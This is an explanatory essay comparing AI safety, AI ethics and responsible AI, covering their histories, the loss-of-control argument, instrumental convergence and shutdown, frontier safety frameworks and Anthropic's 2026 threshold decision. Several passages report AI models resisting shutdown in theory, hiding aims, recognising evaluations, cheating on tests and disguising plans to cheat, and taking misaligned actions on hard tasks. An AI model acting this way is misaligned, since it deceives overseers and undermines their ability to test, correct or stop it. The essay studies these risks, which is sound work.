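# AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI compared

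## What the three labels mean and where they came from

AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI are three names for work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI safety mostly worry about severe harm from very capable systems, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist, or a system that pursues goals nobody meant it to have and escapes human control. People in AI ethics study the moral and social effects of AI, above all discrimination, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and the way AI shifts power from some people to others. Responsible AI is what organisations tend to call the policies, reviews and records they use to govern the AI they build or buy. The three overlap a good deal, and writers use each name in more than one way.

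A few other terms recur in all of this work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, that need not end humanity. People often confuse the two. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program.

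Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values intended for it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write that these intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a survey of the evidence that began at the request of governments. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that a system might follow people's stated preferences, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their interests or their values, and that these can conflict. In practice, researchers often have a more modest aim. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, notes that the current emphasis tends to be on how systems behave.

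Algorithmic bias, finally, means systematic differences in a system's errors or decisions that disadvantage a group of people. A credit-scoring model that wrongly turns down reliable borrowers more often in one ethnic group than in another is biased in this sense, however accurate it is overall. (Engineers also use "bias" for one of the numbers inside a model. That is an unrelated piece of mathematics.)

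### Three frames

The political communication scholar Robert Entman offered a useful way to compare rival accounts of the same subject. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters singled out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side. Readers who accepted the problem and its cause were then likely to accept the remedy.

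What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options in terms of deaths (400 people would die for certain, or there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die), only 22 per cent chose the certain one.

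Entman's four functions sort the three agendas roughly as follows. The last column adds the people whom each one mainly addresses.

| Agenda | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Severe harm from highly capable AI: misuse, misaligned goals, loss of human control | Capabilities that outrun anyone's ability to understand and control them; malicious users | It is reckless to gamble with mass casualties or with humanity's future, even at low odds | Alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards that tighten as capability grows | Frontier developers, technical researchers, national governments |
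| AI ethics | Discrimination, surveillance, unaccountable decisions, concentrated power | Data, design choices and institutions that carry existing inequality into new systems | It is unjust to load harm on people who had no say | Audits, participation, rights to contest decisions, legal limits, sometimes not building the system | Affected communities, scholars, civil society, regulators |
| Responsible AI | Systems that fail, break rules or hurt people while an organisation answers for them | Missing roles, reviews and records | An organisation owes care to those its systems affect and must answer for the results | Policies, impact assessments, documentation, monitoring | Managers, product teams, customers, regulators |

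People working in these fields don't fit the table neatly. Entman points out that a text need not perform all four functions. A company's checklist, for example, may contain many remedies and hardly any moral judgement. The biggest difference is probably in the column for causes. Work in AI ethics usually takes a sociotechnical view, which treats harm as the product of a system together with the people and institutions around it. Much of AI safety looks for the danger in what a model can do and is disposed to do. The two fields also differ in timing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares a large body of papers from both, and describes AI ethics as long occupied with injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety as mainly anticipatory.

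### Where the labels came from

AI safety has two roots, and the older one is ordinary accident prevention. A safety engineer lists the ways in which using a designed system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, could go wrong, estimates how likely each one is, and recommends changes that reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), give the textbook names for these steps: hazard identification, risk analysis and risk management. Applied to AI, the method involves checking whether software still does what its designers promised when conditions are unusual. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still uses "safety" in this sense, to cover mathematical proofs that a system behaves correctly, the rigorous validation that regulators often require in aviation and medical diagnosis, and the extra precautions that robots and autonomous vehicles need.

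The other root is philosophical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, asked what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. They argued that almost any goal is compatible with great intelligence, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily share human goals. Whatever its goals, it could pursue them better if it survived, acquired resources and kept those goals from being changed, so it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, defends this reasoning but grants that it is less certain than a mathematical theorem. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the present field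 from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave engineers a list of problems to work on.

AI ethics draws on computer ethics, a branch of philosophy that took shape in the 1970s and 1980s. James Moor's 1985 essay "What Is Computer Ethics?" argued that computers keep giving people new powers before anyone has worked out rules for using them. AI ethics also draws on science and technology studies, which examines how societies and machines shape each other. In a 1980 essay, Langdon Winner asked whether artifacts have politics, and much of AI ethics consists of arguing that they do and giving specific examples.

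*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to empirical work in the 2010s that documented discrimination in systems already in use, in face analysis (where *Gender Shades* is the best-known study), search engines and health care. Researchers could publish this work at two conferences that began in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Philosophical and empirical researchers have sometimes disagreed. Silva and Oduro report a complaint from within the field that Western philosophy tends to treat ethical concerns as speculative puzzles with universal answers, which is little help to a person whom a particular system has wronged.

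Responsible AI comes from business. Corporate responsibility is the older idea that a firm owes something to people besides its shareholders, and around 2018 the large technology companies applied it to AI by publishing principles. Google issued its list in June 2018, after employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project. Microsoft's list, from the same year, named fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability, so responsible AI included both fairness and safety among a company's responsibilities from the start.

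*What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* (Lynch, 2022) gives two Northeastern University researchers' reasons for preferring the term "responsible AI". Ricardo Baeza-Yates says that calling AI "trustworthy" means asking users to rely on something that does not always work, and Cansu Canca objects that "ethical AI" makes the machine sound like a moral agent. Baeza-Yates concedes that responsibility is also a human trait, but says the law has long extended it to institutions, which are what he has in mind.

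### Labels that move

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Häggström recalls him admitting that only months earlier he had mistakenly thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" more or less synonymous. The abstract of *Approaches to Understanding AI*, a panel held at a machine-learning conference in 2019, names ethics, fairness and safety as three dominant approaches to the subject. It lists fairness separately from ethics and does not include responsible AI among them.

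Of the three labels, "AI safety" has changed most in how it is used. Many engineers once used it mainly to mean that a machine such as a self-driving car would not hit anyone. In 2020, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone) still listed self-driving accidents beside privacy and algorithmic bias as standard examples of present-day concerns. Six years later, Singapore AISI's agenda for AI safety research excludes self-driving cars because it deals with general-purpose AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini maintain that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself. Two groups probably used the phrase for different things and one group became much more prominent, rather than a new meaning replacing an old one.

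Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three current uses of the term "AI safety." It can mean all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, only work on catastrophic harm from future systems, or the application of safety engineering to AI. They suspect that many researchers would endorse the first definition if asked but use the second when deciding whose work counts. They prefer the first because the field's boundaries affect who is heard when governments ask for experts. They count research on bias and privacy as safety research, but even this broadest definition leaves out some of AI ethics, including questions about who may legitimately hold power and about justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

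Definitions of AI safety also differ on whether it covers deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and treats security as separate. Bengio and colleagues count a system as safe only if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction.

"Responsible AI" has at least two meanings, one broad and one narrow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it as what they call a pragmatic umbrella for all efforts, technical and social, to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial, so their "responsible AI divide" is the dispute between safety and ethics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about the field, defines the term similarly broadly. It sorts the dimensions of responsible AI into three layers, with fairness and privacy in the first, safety and security in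 the second, and accountability in the third. The business press uses the term more narrowly. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst writing for TechTarget, likens ethical AI to a company's vision and responsible AI to the playbook for carrying it out.

Depending on the usage, each field can contain the others. For Canca and Baeza-Yates, AI ethics is a component of responsible AI. In *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), safety is one of the goals of responsible AI, and it includes machine ethics, itself a part of AI ethics. McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), puts the whole debate under "AI safety", with the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru pictured among the participants.

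This affects anyone who tries to measure the fields. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of AI safety for their count of research papers because developers act on that definition. Roytburg and Miller had included work on robustness and explanation, so their safety category was broader. Claims about the size or growth rate of AI safety mean little unless the reader knows which papers were counted.

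From here on, "AI safety" means work on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, especially from misuse, misaligned goals and loss of human control. "AI ethics" means work on the moral and social effects of AI, especially discrimination, privacy, accountability and the distribution of power. "Responsible AI" means the policies, reviews and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. The umbrella sense appears only where a particular writer uses it, and is flagged each time.

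### Ng's case against "AI safety"

Entman reports the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or may not make sense to the audience. People therefore have reason to contest which label is used. In February 2025, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposed dropping the term "AI safety" in favour of "responsible AI" in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025). That same week, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

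Ng argues that nobody talks about "laptop safety" because a laptop is not in itself safe or unsafe, though people can use it well or badly. AI is likewise a general-purpose technology, he reasons, so whether it does harm depends on the application. He agrees that some applications are harmful and wants to stamp out several, among them sexual deepfakes of real people, misinformation and unsafe medical diagnoses. He dislikes the term "AI safety" because it suggests that the technology needs fixing. In his view, "responsible AI" reminds people that the duty falls on them, as builders and as users. He also has a political motive, as he believes that the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park slowed down European AI with "science-fiction" fears and made nobody safer.

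In Entman's terms, Ng wants to change the diagnosis of causes, which also changes the remedies. If harm comes from applications, it makes sense to regulate applications and leave the makers of general-purpose models largely alone. This seems right for some harms. For example, a person who makes a pornographic image of a classmate has done something wrong with a tool that other people use innocently.

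Ng himself supplies a counterexample. He writes that an unsafe aeroplane is one with a large chance of mishap even when an attentive and skilled pilot is flying it, because the risk lies in how it was built. The dispute is therefore about whether a frontier model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, and in several respects it looks like an aeroplane. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's own propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, though no customer applied them to that purpose. The European Union's AI Act, which they quote, ties "systemic risk" to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", so it also locates a hazard in the model.

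People who don't fear extinction can make this objection too. If a language model has absorbed stereotypes from its training data, every product built on it starts out with them, and even a conscientious firm that rents the model may be unable to remove them. The same flaw could be trivial in a program that writes limericks and serious in one that summarises medical records. But some of the risk was there before anyone chose an application, and Ng's vocabulary has no obvious way to describe it. Changing the name would not settle the matter. Stanford HAI prefers the term "responsible AI" and still includes robustness and safety among its dimensions, though both depend partly on how engineers build a system.

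### Near-term and long-term

For years, the usual shorthand was that AI ethics dealt with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) called this split fuzzy and warned that the perception of a division can become self-fulfilling.

Prunkl and Whittlestone had already shown that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four different things. The first is capabilities, or whether a researcher studies today's systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impacts, or whether she cares about immediate effects or effects far in the future. The third is certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem, and the fourth is extremity, or how large the harm might be. All four are matters of degree, and research can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For instance, somebody may study the distant effects of present systems by asking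 how products that collect a lot of data are changing what people expect of privacy.

This confusion has led people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom's argument did not assume that it would come soon. The two men disagreed about whether work on the risk was already important and feasible. In an older remark, Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was mostly about certainty, though it sounds like one about dates, because he was asking how anyone could work productively on a problem so far from present experience.

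Häggström adds a simpler objection, that the forecast dates have moved closer. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By the middle of 2024, he notes, estimates were often under ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts expected it within the decade. He proposed abandoning the terms. His case has grown stronger since. Singapore AISI's 2026 agenda warns that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible "within months or years", and it discusses how developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

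Häggström's objection depends on forecast timelines, which can lengthen again, but Prunkl and Whittlestone's does not. A biased policing system that a city installs this year is a near-term problem, yet its effects could outlive everyone who approved it if it determines which neighbourhoods' residents get criminal records.

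## How AI safety turns warnings about powerful systems into tests and thresholds

The argument that made AI safety a separate field is about losing control. In its shortest form it goes like this:

1. People can build AI systems that far outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and they may do so fairly soon.
2. Such a system may end up with goals that differ from the ones its makers intended.
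3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. So people could lose control of such a system, perhaps permanently.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more careful version of the argument, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. He adds that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build these systems, and that it will be much harder to build one that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that looks good enough to deploy. He gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and arrives at about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised this to more than 10 per cent. The estimate is a personal judgement, which he calls highly unstable, but separating the premises forces critics to say which one they think is wrong.

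### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that such systems are coming at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose view Justen summarises in *A guide to the AI tribes*, hold that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was, and that people should not treat it as an impending superintelligence. Häggström argues that such systems are feasible because evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and it would be very surprising if that search had found the best possible design. His argument assumes that intelligence is a matter of processing information, and it doesn't address when the machines might arrive. The trend in AI capabilities is better evidence about timing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI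 models. The tests measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and the length of task that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, and a model could write excellent code without being able to run a coup. Still, the claim that very capable systems are too remote to think about is much less plausible than it once was.

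The claim that a system's goals may differ from ours is almost trivially true. As Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires a system that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

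But a system can know what people value without valuing it. Häggström makes this point against two critics who think a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. The machine might work out that people consider this wrong and do it anyway. A good answer in a chat is also weak evidence of what a model does when it is stuck on a hard task. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had seen its models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, according to the brokerage Webull. Those models could presumably have explained what their users wanted. But Anthropic thought this behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

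Philosophers have argued most about the claim about resources and shutdown, which Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Russell summed up the intuition in a line quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, most people who want some power don't want to rule the world.

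In 2021 the researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the intuition on a mathematical footing. Thorstad explains their model in detail. An agent moves between states of the world, and a reward function gives each state a score. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, whatever it turned out to want:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

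Here V*(s) is the best total score the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the score for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later scores. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of shuffling the scores among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer.

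A toy example shows why agents may tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. If we assign three different scores to the states at random, one of the room's two states will have the highest score two-thirds of the time, so two-thirds of these agents will avoid shutdown.

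Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of, say, ten states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same reasoning, the highest score now falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so most agents should go there. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If instead a clever agent would notice that the ten states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. This looks like a serious problem for the theorem, but less so for the informal claim, which doesn't depend on real systems getting their goals by shuffling scores among states.

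Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that this claim contains an element of truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, so it could succeed even if most do not.

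*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the standard case for thinking owners couldn't turn off a power-seeking AI system needs substantial extra assumptions, since the system might have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that conflict with preserving itself. The paper also finds the experimental evidence for that case too thin so far. People sometimes compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands, but Carlsmith grants that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that creates AI.

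Those who worry reply that a dangerous system wouldn't reveal that it was dangerous. Häggström describes how it could hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, and how, even without a robot body, it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind, and there isn't enough evidence to determine whether their present tendencies would develop into one.

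This shows that the risk depends heavily on how far a system's goals can go wrong and what the system could do to pursue them, but not that catastrophe is likely. Researchers can at least try to test particular systems for harmful goals and for the ability to act on them.

### Five problems for engineers

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them then at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. (Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.) They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of a machine-learning system. Their running example was a cleaning robot. Roytburg and Miller list the five problems they named:

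- Negative side effects are damage that a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it to care. A robot told to move a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path.
- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking everything it does would cost too much. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but it can't ask its owner about every object on the floor.
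- Safe exploration means trying new things without doing irreparable harm. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, so long as it never puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions unlike those of training. Another of Thorstad's examples is an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were plenty, and went on to strip places where there were few.

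A researcher can build any of these into a small simulation, measure how often it happens and try to reduce it. This work doesn't require a belief in superintelligence, which is probably why the paper reached engineers who had no patience for the philosophy. Roytburg and Miller still connect the list to older worries. For example, they link side effects to Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising something cleverer than oneself. Much of the present field came from this agenda, including interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

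Thorstad complains that many of the stock examples of reward hacking involve very simple systems, and he is right that we can learn little about a language model from a tomato-watering agent. But reward hacking has also occurred in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models cheated on tests of their performance and learned to disguise their plans to cheat.

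### From a threshold to a safeguard

*Concrete Problems* covered accidents but not deliberate misuse. The frontier safety framework, now the field's best-known product, is a developer's published policy that ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, and it covers both. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, eleven companies have since adopted similar policies.

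Developers turn warnings into tests and thresholds by making conditional promises. A developer names a capability it fears, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much help would be too much. It then tests its models, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. These may include filters on what users can ask, or better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Some developers promise to stop work altogether at a high enough level. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they sensibly strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

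Not every policy has all these parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's survey of twelve policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

Most frameworks cover three groups of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The last group needs a qualification. In the comparison that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, only xAI and the Korean company Naver use the words "loss of control", while others list automated AI research, autonomy or misalignment. Six examples from that comparison show the range:

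| Developer | Risks covered | Response at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Halt development until specified safeguards are in place |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Stop development |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Heighten safeguards in high-risk scenarios |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Do not deploy |
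| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | Obtain approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use, including illegal discrimination | Adapt extra safeguards to the system and its use |

Most safety frameworks don't cover discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks trigger no response when a model works worse for one racial group, or systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. Bengio and colleagues add that unlawful surveillance and sexual imagery made without consent also get less emphasis. One reason may be that the frameworks rely on thresholds, which suit dangers that appear once models become capable enough, whereas a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, and often more easily.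 But NVIDIA's policy shows that a company can include discrimination in its framework.

### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is a detailed example with four thresholds. One covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another covers help for well-resourced teams developing new ones. The third covers misaligned systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research. Cyberattacks have no separate threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave them out of the core threats.

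A company can meet the research threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with more acceleration likely to follow. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one year. For example, if the computing power a developer uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

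On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the events that led to this statement. In August the company had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 9 November it published a document saying that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy takes expectations into account. This rule makes sense because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmark results reveal it.

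To meet its obligations under the decision, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and better internal red-teaming. Its risk reports must describe its progress on this work, subject to outside review. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop development. The company also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

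Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it won't carry out. That seems right, but the policy is still weakest under close competition, when developers have most reason to cut corners.

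### Audiences and money

Developers are the most important audience for this work because only they can run the tests before release and decide what to do about the results. Governments are the other large audience. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies committed to publish frameworks, and some laws, such as California's SB 53, now build on them. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for these governments. They may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

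Much of the money for AI safety has come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made risks from advanced AI an official focus in 2016 and has since given the cause more than $530 million, according to Justen, whose employer it funds. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he reportedly moved the stake, by then worth over $500 million, into a separate nonprofit in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Some of the same people have therefore paid for work on the risk, invested in a company that creates it, and helped to run that company, though these ties don't make anybody's research wrong.

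Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, who studied how AI safety grew as a field, describe it as an epistemic community, a network of people who share moral commitments and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They argue that its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions help to sustain one another. A newcomer might read a forum, take its career advice, win a prize and then do research that the forum discusses. Silva and Oduro, drawing on this work, call the community dynamic but insular and note that it developed mainly outside universities. Its members disagree about Anthropic. Justen reports that many people close to Yudkowsky regard the company as a hypocrite, while many around Coefficient Giving see it as the cautious developer that might save the day.

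The field is less preoccupied with extinction than a history of its funders suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found a great deal of practical work on present systems, including how to interpret them and how to make them withstand deliberate attacks. They warn that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the existential risk. According to Justen, campaigners have also broadened their concerns since 2023 to include job losses, child safety and concentrated power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with AI.

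The same report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, and left the rest to other bodies. So although AI safety researchers study much more than extinction, the field's most official publication has moved further from the concerns of AI ethics.

### Who sets the thresholds, and what the tests miss

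The obvious weakness of a frontier safety framework is that the company it binds also writes it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board's explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risk that other developers already create. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so firms can behave differently while claiming to meet similar commitments. Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Companies have also kept their past voluntary commitments unevenly, with the worst record on securing model weights, according to a study cited in a late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

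Outside reviewers help to a limited extent. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. With such a small margin, the result depends heavily on who makes the estimate. The public can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,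 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true. The company writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge every developer's safety case.

Honest testers can also miss dangers because models become too capable for the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer tell them apart. A worse problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and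 that they notice they are being evaluated more often than it thinks. More tests of the same kind won't fix this, which is one reason researchers are interested in interpretability. They would depend less on a model's behaviour if they could reliably read its intentions from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do.

Richard Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They took the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, reduced each model's results to one number for general capability, and checked how closely its scores on safety benchmarks followed that number. On many of the benchmarks, they followed it closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its "safety" scores rise and announce progress without having done any safety work. The larger model might really be more truthful, for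 example, and its users would benefit. But the improvement would have come without safety work, so it would be weak evidence that safety research was keeping pace. Tests for dangerous capabilities largely escape this criticism because nobody presents a high score on them as good news.

### Which concerns people have now observed

By late 2026, some of what the field had warned about had happened. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The misaligned actions that Anthropic disclosed in August closely resemble the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described ten years earlier. Anthropic also says AI is already speeding up its own research, although it based its November decision partly on a forecast.

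The evidence on weapons is more indirect. According to Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. This is a judgement about capability and is not based on any known attack. It calls for safeguards such as classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous requests, but the security blog's commentary reports that a gap in the company's classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

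Nobody has observed an AI system permanently escaping human control, the event that the argument began with. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. It thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was no longer certain enough of them to keep that rating.

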